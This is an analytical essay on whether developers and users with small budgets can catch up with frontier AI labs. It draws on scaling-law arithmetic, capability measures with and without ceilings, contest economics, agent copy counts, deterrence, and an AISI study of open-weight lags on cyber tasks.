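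### A constant budget against a growing one

Language models learn by predicting the next token of a text, and their prediction error, or loss, falls in a fairly regular way as developers use more computation:

error = A · C^(−α) + L₀

C is effective compute, the computation spent on training multiplied by gains in algorithms and hardware. L₀ is a floor that no model's error can get below, because text is partly unpredictable. A sets the scale, and the scaling exponent α determines how quickly the error falls towards the floor. If α is 0.154, halving the error above the floor takes about 90 times as much effective compute.

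Both developers start with the same effective compute, C₀. Better chips and algorithms, which both can use, multiply it by s each year. The frontier developer's growing spending multiplies its own effective compute by a further f each year. After t years, the difference in error is

gap = A · (s^t · C₀)^(−α) − A · (s^t · f^t · C₀)^(−α)

The floor is the same for both, so it cancels out. Gundlach and colleagues take s to be about 3.9 (1.4 from hardware times 2.8 from algorithms) and f to be about 3.6. With rounder values of 4 and 3, an exponent of 0.154 and a starting error of 1 above the floor, the formula becomes

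gap = 4^(−0.154t) − 12^(−0.154t)

| Year | Error, constant budget | Error, frontier | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.808 | 0.682 | 0.126 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 0.527 | 0.317 | 0.210 | 1.7 |
| 4 | 0.426 | 0.216 | 0.209 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 0.118 | 0.022 | 0.096 | 5.4 |

The difference in error between the two developers is widest after about 3.4 years, at 0.21, and falls to 0.10 after ten, because by then the frontier developer has hardly any error left to remove while the other still has plenty. But after ten years the other developer's error is 5.4 times as high as the frontier developer's, and that ratio keeps growing by 18% a year. The gap therefore eventually narrows when measured as a difference but keeps widening as a ratio.

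The lag grows too. After ten years, the developer on a constant budget has reached the error that the frontier developer reached after 5.6 years, a lag of 4.4 years. After twenty years the lag is nearly nine years, although the difference in error has almost disappeared.

Year 0 is when the constant budget was enough to train a leading model. Gundlach and colleagues put this at 2017 for a budget of $1,000, so by their formula the gap for a developer with that budget was widest around 2020.

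The exponent affects only the timing. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, measured an exponent of 0.093 in their own experiments and cited another study that found 0.092 to 0.106. At 0.093, the gap still peaks at 0.21, but it does so after 5.7 years and takes more than 16 years to fall to 0.10.

### What prediction error leaves out

It is hard to say what a difference in error of 0.10 means to a user. Gundlach and colleagues offer one interpretation. An ideal observer sees the probabilities that two models give to each token of a human text and has to decide which model predicts it better. At a 5% risk of choosing wrongly, the observer needs on average

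tokens needed ≈ 2.65 / difference in error

In their fit, a $1,000 training run starts with an error of about 0.85 above the floor, so the differences in the table shrink by the same factor. The observer then needs about 15 tokens when the gap is widest and 32 after ten years, so the gap does narrow, but 32 tokens is still only a couple of sentences.

A small average difference can also hide a large difference on a particular skill. Few tokens on the internet are answers to arithmetic problems, so a model that cannot do arithmetic does only slightly worse on average. Gundlach and colleagues give this example themselves. They are unsure whether their argument extends to models that learn by trial and error or from data the models generate.

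Developers now do much of their training by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposes prediction error as a common measure of progress across companies in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. His counterpart at Anthropic, Kaplan (2026), points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that this measure takes no account of reinforcement learning. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives some of Anthropic's figures. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same prediction error but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower prediction error than o3 (0.876 against 0.902) but also a lower index score (137 against 149). Two developers' models could therefore have almost the same prediction error but very different capabilities.

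### Measures with a ceiling and measures without

Fogelson and colleagues therefore ask the same question about any measure of capability that changes smoothly with training compute and never falls as compute rises. Suppose one developer's effective compute grows by a factor a each year and another's by a larger factor b, with both factors above 1. Fogelson and colleagues call a measure "meek" if the difference between the two developers on that measure eventually shrinks to zero whatever a, b and the starting point are, and "mighty" otherwise.

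Every measure with an upper limit is meek, because once the slower developer is close to the limit, the faster one cannot be much better. This includes benchmarks, whose scores cannot exceed 100%. Prediction error is also meek, because it cannot fall below a minimum.

Measures without an upper limit are harder to satisfy. For these, the gap vanishes only if the measure grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute:

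P(C) / log log C → 0 as C grows

Here P(C) is the score at compute C. The proof also requires that the rate at which P rises with log log C eventually moves in only one direction.

The double logarithm appears because compute grows exponentially. On a measure equal to log C, the frontier's lead in the example above rises by log 3 every year. On a measure equal to log log C, the gap settles at log(log 12 / log 4), or about 0.58 with natural logarithms. The gap disappears only on a measure that grows more slowly than log log C.

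Log log C grows extremely slowly. Raising compute from 10²⁵ to 10⁵⁰ operations increases it only from 4.05 to 4.75. Hardly any measure people use for AI grows both this slowly and without limit, so in practice the question is nearly always whether the measure has a ceiling.

The Epoch Capabilities Index has no ceiling. Fogelson and colleagues note that the capability estimates in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* rise roughly in line with the logarithm of compute. On such a scale, a developer with a constant budget falls behind by the same number of points every year. But the benchmark scores that the index predicts have a ceiling. On WeirdML, a model with an index score of 150 should score 20 percentage points more than one with 140. For models with index scores of 200 and 190, the predicted WeirdML scores are 98.7% and 97.3%, so the same ten-point gap makes almost no difference to anyone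 whose work resembles WeirdML.

*general capability and capabilities generally have no good y* argues that AI capability has no natural unit, so progress looks different depending on the axis chosen. If capability were proportional to METR's task horizon, for instance, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would be a bigger advance than everything that came before Opus 4.5.

### Two software engineers

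Fogelson and colleagues illustrate the difference with two engineers who use coding agents. The first checks the agent's work every few hours and wants everything done since the last check to be correct. The second wants to hand over the longest task that the agent can finish with a tolerable risk of failure. Both prefer better models, but the first engineer's results cannot improve beyond 100% correct, while the second engineer's tasks can keep getting longer without limit.

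A simple model that they cite connects the two. If a task has n steps and the agent gets each step wrong with probability ε, independently of the others, then

chance of success = (1 − ε)^n

longest task with a 50% chance of success ≈ 0.69 / ε steps

Suppose that both developers' agents fail on 1% of steps in year 0 and that this rate then falls in proportion to the errors in the first table. The first engineer's tasks have 100 steps:

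| Year | Success on 100 steps, constant budget | Success on 100 steps, frontier | Difference in points | Longest task, constant budget | Longest task, frontier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | 37% | 0 | 69 steps | 69 steps |
| 1 | 44% | 50% | 6 | 85 | 101 |
| 5 | 71% | 86% | 15 | 201 | 469 |
| 10 | 89% | 98% | 9 | 586 | 3,180 |
| 20 | 98.6% | 99.95% | 1 | 4,960 | 146,000 |

After twenty years, both engineers are comparing the same two agents. The first can use the cheaper developer's agent and hardly notice the difference, but the second would be giving up tasks 29 times as long as those it can do.

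Real agents can notice a mistake and go back, so their steps are not independent. Fogelson and colleagues also project from METR's measurements, comparing a leading model and a constant-budget model that both start at GPT-4's level. In their calculation, the gap in success on one-hour tasks peaks at about 34 percentage points in 2026 and falls to about one point by 2035, while the gap in task horizon passes 5,000 years of work by 2040. Nobody could check a model's work on a task that long, and they describe these figures as stylised estimates, not forecasts. The trend they extend was already too slow by early 2026, when it implied a horizon of about three hours for the leading model, but METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours.

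The first engineer's preference can change even if the work stays the same. After ten years, the agent from the developer on a constant budget fails on 11% of the 100-step tasks, and the frontier agent fails on 2%. The first agent's failure rate is nine percentage points higher, or five times as high. If a failure takes an hour to repair, nine points may not matter much. If a failure can take a hotel's bookings offline, the firm may count failures rather than successes, and so care about the ratio.

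Reliability engineers count "nines", so 99% is two nines and 99.9% is three. Each extra nine means a tenth as many errors, which at an exponent of 0.154 requires about three million times as much effective compute. The developer on a constant budget needs almost 11 years to add a nine, and the frontier developer needs six years. The number of nines has no ceiling, so the gap never closes on this measure.

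Stakes can rise in the same way. Fogelson and colleagues consider a model whose rate of harmful behaviour falls while the harm from each incident grows, because more capable models can do more damage. The expected harm, which is the rate multiplied by the harm per incident, can keep growing even as the rate approaches zero, so a benchmark that records only the rate would be misleading. For the regional hospital's discharge letters, a plain difference in error rates is a reasonable measure, because the number of letters is fairly stable and the harm from a bad one does not grow from year to year.

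### Running models instead of training them

Most small actors never train a model, and for them convergence could come much sooner. Gundlach and colleagues consider a user who can pay one cent per million tokens. They assume that the cost of running a model of given capability falls by a factor of nine each year, the slowest rate Cottier and colleagues had found. The same money then runs a model nine times as large each year. Under the usual rules for efficient training, a model nine times as large takes 81 times as much training compute. The frontier's effective compute grows only about 14-fold a year in their analysis, so the user can soon afford to run the largest model that exists, which closes the gap.

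The result holds for any fall faster than the square root of 14, or about 3.7-fold a year, not only for the ninefold rate. Emberson and Roodman's 13-fold estimate and the fivefold rate for levels that are a couple of years old both exceed that threshold. The average posted price in Zhu's index fell by only 40% a year, well below the threshold, so a buyer who does not look for the cheapest adequate model might never catch up.

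The calculation assumes that somebody trains these models and sells access to them at cost, and that leading models do not need more tokens for each answer. Gundlach and colleagues offer mixed evidence. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, models costing between $0.50 and $1 per million tokens had come much closer to the best models at any price, but the test has a ceiling, so some convergence was inevitable. When they compared models by number of parameters, the gap looked constant or growing.

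A buyer can also spend more on inference for each task. Fogelson and colleagues ask what happens if two actors have equally well-trained models but one has a much faster-growing budget for this. When a model makes k attempts and something checks the answers, a common pattern is

log(success rate) ≈ a · k^b

where a and b are negative. Suppose that one attempt succeeds 30% of the time and b is −0.3 (invented values). With ten attempts the success rate is 55%, and with a thousand it is 86%. If both actors can later afford a thousand times as many attempts, the rates are 93% and 98%. The richer actor still makes a hundred times as many attempts, but the gap has fallen from 31 points to about five.

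A small actor may not be able to make up for a weaker model by running it for longer. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from MIRI, a research institute that works on the dangers of advanced AI, found that scores stopped rising after a certain number of tokens. Models trained with more compute scored higher at any inference budget.

Fogelson and colleagues leave two cases open. In one, the leader's training and inference budgets both grow. In the other, the richer actor uses its inference budget to do more tasks, without spending more on each. The second case matters a great deal to the two-person software firm. If it runs one agent and a competitor runs a thousand copies of the same agent, both get the same benchmark scores, but the competitor may get far more work done.

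### How well the assumptions hold

Few important developers have a constant budget. Moonshot and Z.ai train much larger models than they did two years ago. This helps explain why open-weight models have not fallen several months further behind each year, which is what the formula implies for a constant budget. If a follower always spends a tenth as much as the leader, the values above give it a steady lag of about 11 months. The actual lag has mostly been shorter, probably because followers also copy methods and distil the leaders' models.

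The leaders' training runs may also have grown more slowly than the formula assumes. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations in 2023. If spending had tripled every year and hardware had improved 1.4-fold a year, a leading run would have passed 10²⁷ operations by 2026. But Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, says that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Spending on experiments may have grown faster than spending on single runs. If the leaders' runs stopped growing, the gap would stop widening even if capability were measured as the logarithm of compute.

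Algorithmic progress is only partly shared. The next table keeps the frontier developer's effective compute growing 12-fold a year and varies how much of the progress reaches the developer on a constant budget:

| Yearly growth in the constant-budget developer's effective compute | Widest gap in error | Gap after 10 years | Gap after 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-fold (all progress shared) | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
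| 2-fold | 0.44 | 0.32 | 0.12 |
| 1.4-fold (better hardware only) | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.35 |

The gap still closes in the end in every row, but in the last one it takes most of a career.

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to separate shared progress from companies' private techniques, using 809 models released between late 2022 and early 2025. They found that shared progress had multiplied effective compute by 7.5 over about a year and a half, faster than the 2.8-fold a year in the formula. Nearly all of that gain came early, and their estimates show no further gain between the middle and last thirds of the period. Private techniques also mattered, with Microsoft getting about 60 times as much out of its training compute as small developers did. The estimates for OpenAI and Anthropic were too imprecise to establish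 any advantage.

Mertens and colleagues attribute 80–90% of performance at the frontier to the amount of compute. Private techniques did more to improve small models than to improve the best ones. This is mostly encouraging for small actors who use models, and less so for anyone who hopes to train a leading model cheaply. The study leaves out reasoning models, and its compute figures for closed models are rough outside estimates.

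A more serious problem is that some algorithms may help only developers who already have a lot of compute. Earlier research had estimated that algorithms made training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues removed individual improvements from small models and retrained the models to measure how much each improvement contributed. The improvements they tested explained less than a tenfold gain, or less than a hundredfold after adding estimates from other studies. Most of the unexplained gain seems to come from the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. In their experiments, the transformer was about 8 times as efficient as the older design at one level of performance and 29 times as efficient at a more demanding one. Extrapolated to the training runs of 2023, the transformer's advantage was hundreds of times.

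At the smallest scales discussed, algorithms improved only about 20-fold in a decade, less than the 32-fold improvement in hardware. A developer at that scale would gain about 1.9-fold a year from both together, close to the middle row of the table. But the experiments used models of at most 29 million parameters, and even a $1,000 budget buys thousands of times as much computation as the smallest runs discussed. A small state with $10 million to spend could train at a scale where the transformer's full advantage applies. The slower algorithmic progress probably affects mainly hobbyists and poorly funded academics.

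The pattern might also result from what researchers were looking for. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that developers may have found methods suited to large scale because they were scaling up. If more of them had to work with fixed budgets, they might find methods that help small developers more.

The theorem still holds for measures with a ceiling, as long as some progress continues to reach everyone. But all of this affects how long small actors have to wait, as does the difficulty of the work. If the first engineer's tasks had 1,000 steps instead of 100, the gap in success would be about 50 points after ten years and still 13 after twenty. For most of that time, the engineer could not tell from experience that the measure had a ceiling. Thompson was more optimistic in a set of slides, and in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* expects models on a constant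 budget to improve as fast as the leaders' "within a few years". That matches the formula's peak after 3.4 years, but at the peak the gap has only stopped growing.

The theorems also do not cover rewards that depend on rank. If a government gives a contract to whichever model scores highest, the frontier developer wins it every year, even after its lead has shrunk to a fraction of a point. Fogelson and colleagues exclude such cases because their framework scores each model on its own, and a model's rank depends on the other models' scores.

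## When only relative position counts

When a contract goes to the highest-scoring model, what an actor gets depends on how it compares with its rivals. People who say only relative position matters think much of AI's value works this way. In such a competition, a cheap model that improves everyone's performance equally doesn't change anyone's rank, and a small actor that always uses the previous generation of models stays behind even though its models improve every year.

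### How economists describe contests

The economist Fred Hirsch, in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976), used the term "positional goods" for things whose value to their owner depends on how much other people have. Standing on tiptoe in a crowd gives a better view only until everyone does it. Hirsch applied the idea to education, where a degree helps less in getting a good job once most applicants have one, even if they have all learned more.

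Edward Lazear and Sherwin Rosen studied a related case in *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts* (1981), in which an employer rewards two workers by rank, as with a promotion. Each worker's output is effort plus luck, and the worker with the higher output wins the whole prize, whatever the margin. A worker's chance of winning depends on the difference between their efforts and on how much luck matters. If both add the same effort, their chances stay the same. An extra hour of work raises a worker's chance less when luck matters more.

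Gordon Tullock, in *Efficient Rent Seeking* (1980), gave a formula for contests in which the ratio between the rivals matters. He had spending on lobbying in mind, but it can also describe AI. If the leader has capability x and the follower has capability y, then

leader's chance of winning = x^r / (x^r + y^r)

The exponent r measures how sensitive the result is to capability. When r is 0, both sides have an equal chance of winning, and when r is very high, the more capable side nearly always wins. If the leader is twice as capable, its chance of winning is 2 / (2 + 1), or 67%, when r is 1, and 2³ / (2³ + 1), or 89%, when r is 3.

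| Leader's capability relative to the follower's | r = 1 | r = 3 | r = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 52% | 57% | 72% |
| 1.5 times | 60% | 77% | 98% |
| 2 times | 67% | 89% | 99.9% |
| 4 times | 80% | 98% | Nearly 100% |

If a new technique doubles both sides' capabilities, the twos cancel and every number in the table stays the same. This is why only relative position matters in any contest that follows the formula.

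Fogelson and colleagues describe a standard way of rating game players in which each player's strength is like a number of lottery tickets and one draw decides the winner. This is Tullock's formula with an exponent of 1. Elo points are the same strengths on a logarithmic scale, so Claude Fable 5's 92-point lead over Kimi K3 in professional work makes it about 1.7 times as strong, which gives it the 63% win rate mentioned earlier. For most uses of AI, nobody has measured how sensitive the outcome is to relative strength.

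### Why cheaper AI may not help either side

Suppose two software firms compete for a contract that would bring a profit of $40,000. Each can improve its bid by spending money on AI, the exponent is 1, and capability is proportional to spending. A firm that spends x dollars against a rival's y dollars can expect to gain

40,000 × x / (x + y) − x

Each firm should keep spending until another dollar adds only a dollar of expected profit. If both do this, each spends $10,000 and wins half the time.

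If the price of AI falls tenfold, each dollar buys both firms ten times as much capability, so the ratio between them doesn't change. Each firm still spends $10,000 and still wins half the time. The hotel chain that awards the contract gets better bids, but the bidders gain nothing. A firm that can afford only $2,000 against a rival's $10,000 wins one time in six, both before and after the price falls.

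In practice, capability rises less than proportionally with spending, which helps the poorer firm. But the example shows that a fast fall in price can be worth nothing to a firm that only wants to beat its rival, even though it greatly benefits a hospital that wants discharge letters written.

### Why the richest developers meet new capabilities first

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, examined how cheaper training affects developers with different budgets. They focused on the performance a developer gets for a given amount of money spent on training computation. That performance rises as chips get cheaper and algorithms improve. For example, training a model to classify a standard set of images with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

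Each such gain has two effects, which a developer cannot separate because they come from the same improvement. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less, so more actors can reach it. The performance effect is that a given budget buys better performance, so the richest actors can reach levels no one has reached before.

Take three developers with constant budgets, and suppose efficiency rises fourfold a year. A new capability, X, needs as much effective compute as $100 million would buy in year 0. (All the figures are invented.)

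| Developer | Spending on each training run | First year with X | Effective compute in year 6, relative to what X needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large company | $40 million | 1 | 1,638 times |
| Smaller company | $4 million | 3 | 164 times |
| Research group | $40,000 | 6 | 1.6 times |

Everyone eventually gets X, but when the research group does, the large company still has a thousand times as much effective compute and has probably found other capabilities in the meantime. Faster progress would shorten the group's delay without changing this ratio. If efficiency rose 16-fold a year, the group would get X about two and a half years after the company instead of five.

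Pilz and colleagues conclude that large investors will usually discover new capabilities first, including dangerous ones, and may briefly have a monopoly on them. They expect smaller companies to specialise. In 2023, several small models did much worse than GPT-4 on general tests but beat it in niches such as finance and role-playing. Where AI systems compete directly, the leader may keep winning even if its advantage is small.

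These conclusions come from a simple model in which budgets stay constant, all developers share the same progress, and everyone uses only models they trained themselves. Pilz and colleagues then relax each assumption. Rising budgets and secret methods widen the leaders' advantage. Published weights and rented access narrow it, because they let the research group skip the training cost and use a model that trails the frontier by months instead of years.

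Later work mostly qualifies the conclusion. Pilz and colleagues had already noted that leaders lose their advantage on tasks with a performance ceiling, and Fogelson and colleagues worked out which measures of capability behave this way. Even when rewards depend on rank, if luck also affects the outcome, the two developers' expected winnings become more equal as their performance converges. Cloutier and colleagues describe a cycle that is consistent with both effects, in which leaders pull ahead and open-weight models then reach the level that created the lead.

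### Converting months of lag into a capability gap

A faster-moving frontier widens the capability gap even if the lag stays the same. For a capability that doubles at a steady rate, Mozilla's formula for the lag can be turned round to give the size of the gap:

leader's capability ÷ follower's capability = 2^(lag ÷ doubling time)

METR (2026) gives a doubling time of about seven months for the frontier's task horizon between 2019 and 2025. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues put it at about 3.6 months.

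| Lag | Horizon doubles every 7 months | Horizon doubles every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1.5-fold gap | 2.2-fold gap |
| 7 months | 2-fold gap | 3.85-fold gap |

Kinniment and colleagues found horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on their new, harder tasks. At the faster rate, a model four months behind the best of these would have a horizon of about 12.5 hours. One seven months behind, roughly where Barry puts open-weight models on cyber tasks, would have a horizon of about seven hours. In a contest with an exponent of 3, the shorter doubling time raises the leader's chance of beating a follower four months behind from 77% to 91%.

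To keep the gap at 1.5-fold, the follower would have to cut its lag from four months to about two. A follower that cuts its lag by less can match new models sooner and still be no closer in capability. This may have happened with open-weight models. Cloutier and colleagues found that these models took 8.5 months to match the first reasoning model, and 4.8 and six months to match the first agentic models. The first lag is a 2.3-fold gap at the old doubling time of seven months, and the later two are 2.5- and 3.2-fold gaps at the new one. The comparison is rough, because horizons may already have been doubling faster than every seven months in early 2025, which would make the earlier gap larger.

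On the Epoch Capabilities Index, too, the same lag in time means a wider gap in points when progress is faster. A six-month lag would be three points at the six points a year that Epoch AI found for non-reasoning models, and seven at the 14 points a year for reasoning models. The most recent rise was faster still. The frontier stood at 162.5 in mid-July 2026, and by 11 November Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 174, according to Mantell and Stewart. Someone with a model as good as July's best was then 11.5 points behind, after less than four months.

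One new model could be an outlier, but other evidence also points to acceleration. Epoch AI found acceleration in three of the four capability measures it examined. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models have improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as before, probably in large part because AI now does some of the research.

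### How far to trust the ratios

A twofold gap in task horizon can mean different things at different task lengths. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 models on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Tasks that take people two to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. For a small actor using a weak model, a large ratio between horizons in the two-to-30-minute range might hardly matter. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rises fairly steadily, so ratios between today's leading models are easier to interpret.

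The horizons themselves are also uncertain. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for errors in METR's estimates of how long people take to complete the tasks. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. For a given lag, the ratio of the leader's horizon to the follower's depends only on the doubling time, because an error that scales both horizons equally cancels out. If the 3.6-month estimate of the doubling time is off by up to 10%, a four-month lag means the leader's horizon is 2.0 to 2.4 times the follower's.

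A more serious doubt is whether real work follows the same trend. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates extrapolated from benchmarks with internal data from OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's own figure and 41 times as long as Google's. A constant overestimate would also cancel out, but Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations implied. If the horizon for real work doubled only once a year, a four-month lag would be a 1.26-fold gap, and even with an exponent of 3 the follower would win a third of the time.

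### More copies of the same model

The leader can also run many more copies of a model. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, estimated that the AI chips manufacturers can make from 2025 through 2027 could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents at once, using today's most capable models. Running day and night, these agents would work as many hours as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. Epoch AI's rougher estimate for a single company like OpenAI is seven million "digital workers" on the tasks AI can already do, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, found that the capacity to run agents grew much faster than computing capacity, which rose 2.6-fold.

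Mantell and Stewart report that 72% of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. If 100 million agents were distributed the same way, 72 million would run in the United States and about 18 million outside those two countries. A small state with 0.01% of the total could run 10,000. Working nonstop, those agents would work as many hours as about 42,000 full-time staff. That is a great deal for a state with a million inhabitants, but the United States would have 7,200 times as many agents.

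Small actors can partly make up for this by choosing a model that needs less computing power. Li and Bye estimate that the same chips could run about 1.9 billion agents on the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro, over ten times as many as on the most capable models. But the leader can also use such a model for easy work and a more capable one for the rest.

How much the extra copies help depends on whether the work can be divided. In a lawsuit with a huge number of documents, a thousand agents can read in an hour what would take one agent six weeks, but they would not write a closing argument a thousand times as good. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam (2026) doubts that large numbers of agents working in parallel can dramatically increase AI's capabilities.

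To compare copies with months of lag, suppose an actor's strength in a contest is

strength = capability × copies^h

where h is 0 if extra copies are useless and 1 if they add in full. Suppose the leader runs 100 times as many copies as the follower. If h is 0.5, that makes it ten times as strong, the same as a 12-month lead when capability doubles every 3.6 months. Even if h is only 0.25, the copies are worth about six months. (Both values of h are guesses.) In work that divides well, a small actor that obtained the frontier model on the day of its release could still be far behind.

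This advantage remains even when models stop improving at a task. Pilz and colleagues suggest that large investors could still defend against weaker actors by running more copies of the models or running them faster.

### Which uses of AI are contests

A use of AI is a contest if your result would get worse when a rival's model improved and yours stayed the same.

| Use | What decides the result | How far it is a contest |
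|---|---|---|
| Short-term trading | Acting on a price difference before other traders do | Almost entirely |
| Military rivalry | Strength relative to the opponent, and the costs each side can bear | Largely |
| Litigation | The better argument, within limits set by the facts and the law | Largely in close cases |
| Bidding for customers | The offer compared with rival offers, and how many customers there are | Partly |
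| Diagnosis | Whether the doctor identifies the illness | Hardly at all |
| Translation | Whether the reader understands the text correctly | Hardly at all |

Trading fits the argument best. As Pilz and colleagues note, a trader who is slightly faster than others can exploit tiny inefficiencies in a market. The opportunity disappears once that trader acts, so the exponent is very high and a trader using an older model may earn nothing.

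In litigation, the importance of relative capability depends on the case. Pilz and colleagues count law as a field of direct competition, since each side tries to defeat the other's argument. But a tenant whose lease plainly entitles them to their deposit needs only a competent letter, even if the landlord has a better model. The exponent is therefore higher in close cases than in clear ones.

Pilz and colleagues point out that when firms compete for customers, better models can make the whole market grow, so a firm with a smaller share may still sell more. The two-person software firm may lose some hotels to a rival with a better model but gain others that could not previously afford a booking system.

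At the other end of the table are tasks such as recognising a patient's pneumonia or understanding a foreign letter, which do not become harder when someone else has a better model. But someone who sells translations competes with other translators, so whether relative position matters depends on the user's situation as well as the task.

### Gains outside the contest

Most small actors use AI both for contests and for other work, so they can win fewer contests and still gain overall. Suppose the software firm has an even chance of winning the $40,000 contract. A cheap model then saves it $30,000 a year in routine work, while its rival gets a model twice as capable. With an exponent of 1, the firm's chance of winning falls from 50% to 33%, which costs it about $6,700 on average and still leaves it about $23,300 better off.

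The lost position would outweigh the software firm's $30,000 saving only if the contracts at stake were worth more than $180,000, six times the saving. With an exponent of 3, the firm's chance of winning falls to 11%, and contracts worth about $77,000 would be enough. The claim that only relative position counts is therefore close to the truth for a firm whose income comes mostly from a few fiercely contested deals, and badly wrong for the hospital. The claim is also closer to the truth if competition makes the software firm pass on its savings to customers, because the firm then keeps less of the $30,000 but still has to compete for the contracts.

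### Contests with a ceiling

In some contests, better performance stops helping above a certain level. Fogelson and colleagues give the example of chess, in which any cheap smartphone can now beat the world champion. A more powerful computer gives no further advantage against human players, though it might still help against the best chess program. Because the ceiling depends on the opponent as much as on the game, it helps small actors less when their rivals also use AI.

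The result also depends on how the judge of the contest measures performance. After ten years, the two coding agents in the earlier example succeeded on 89% and 98% of their tasks. If customers choose in proportion to success rates, the frontier agent is 1.1 times as good and wins 52% of the time with an exponent of 1. If they choose in inverse proportion to failure rates, it is 5.5 times as good and wins 85% of the time with the same exponent.

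A leader can also keep customers after its technical advantage has gone. Pilz and colleagues mention Google, which built its chatbot into its search engine and office software so that switching to an equally good rival would be inconvenient. A leader can use early profits to reach a scale that makes its service cheaper. A small firm that later matches the leader's model may therefore find the market already taken.

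Fogelson and colleagues apply the same reasoning to export controls on chips, which the United States uses to limit a rival's computing power. These controls can keep the rival behind for as long as they remain in place if a capability has no ceiling, but if it has one, they only delay the rival, provided the rival's chips and algorithms keep improving.

### Deterring or resisting a stronger rival

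A follower does not always need to win. The small state cannot defeat a great power, but it may be able to make an attack cost more than it is worth. An attacker that weighs only these things will hold back if

chance of success × value of the prize < cost of attacking

Suppose the prize is worth $1 billion to the attacker, and its AI is twice as capable as the defender's. With an exponent of 3, the attacker succeeds 89% of the time, so to deter an attack, the defender has to make it cost more than $890 million. If the attacker's advantage doubles to fourfold, its chance of success rises to 98%, and the necessary cost rises by only about a tenth, to about $985 million.

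The defender can raise that cost with things that don't require the best AI, such as allies, trained reserves and large numbers of cheap drones. An older model that helps it use them well may be good enough. But the attacker's better AI may also lower the cost of attacking, for instance by finding ways round the drones. In that case relative position matters again, because it affects the right-hand side of the inequality.

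Negotiation is similar. When the small state's officials discuss a data agreement with a richer country, they need to understand every clause and know when to walk away. A model that spots the harmful clauses protects them even if the other side has a better model, unless the better model can draft clauses whose effects their older model misses.

Weaker models can also be enough to do harm. Pilz and colleagues warn that some capabilities may favour attackers so strongly that even a much better model cannot defend against them. In their example, a model that predicts how proteins behave may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent that someone designed with a somewhat weaker model. In such a field, the leader's advantage protects it less than the contest formula suggests, and being far from the frontier does not make a small state any safer.

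Deterrence works worst when attackers spend and risk almost nothing. Someone who tries to break into a ministry's network from abroad can fail a thousand times and try again, and the ministry may never find out who it was.

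## A test case: attackers and defenders using last season's models

Cybersecurity has both fixed thresholds and rivals, so it can test both claims. Many break-ins depend on a software flaw, which a model searching the software either finds or misses. Once users have installed a fix, even a far better model can't exploit that flaw. But defenders have to find and fix the flaw before attackers exploit it, so a cheap model that speeds up both sides equally might not change the outcome.

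Suppose the two-person software firm's booking program has 100 flaws. The best closed model would find 90 of them, and last season's open-weight model would find 60 of those 90. If the firm searches with the open-weight model and repairs all 60, attackers with the same model find nothing, but attackers with the closed model can still find the other 30. The firm therefore needs a model as good as the ones its attackers can get at the time, which may not include the best one on sale.

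### The lag on cyber tasks

The cyber lag of four to seven months mentioned earlier comes from a July 2026 AISI study, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* AISI tested two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, on 70 narrow tasks, each testing a particular skill such as finding weaknesses in software or working with cryptography. The tasks range from ones suited to a technically minded beginner to ones suited to an expert with ten years' experience. The models also attempted a 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 machines. A human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it.

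On the narrow tasks at every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched a closed model five months older. On the simulated network, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI had found longer lags, of six to ten months, for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

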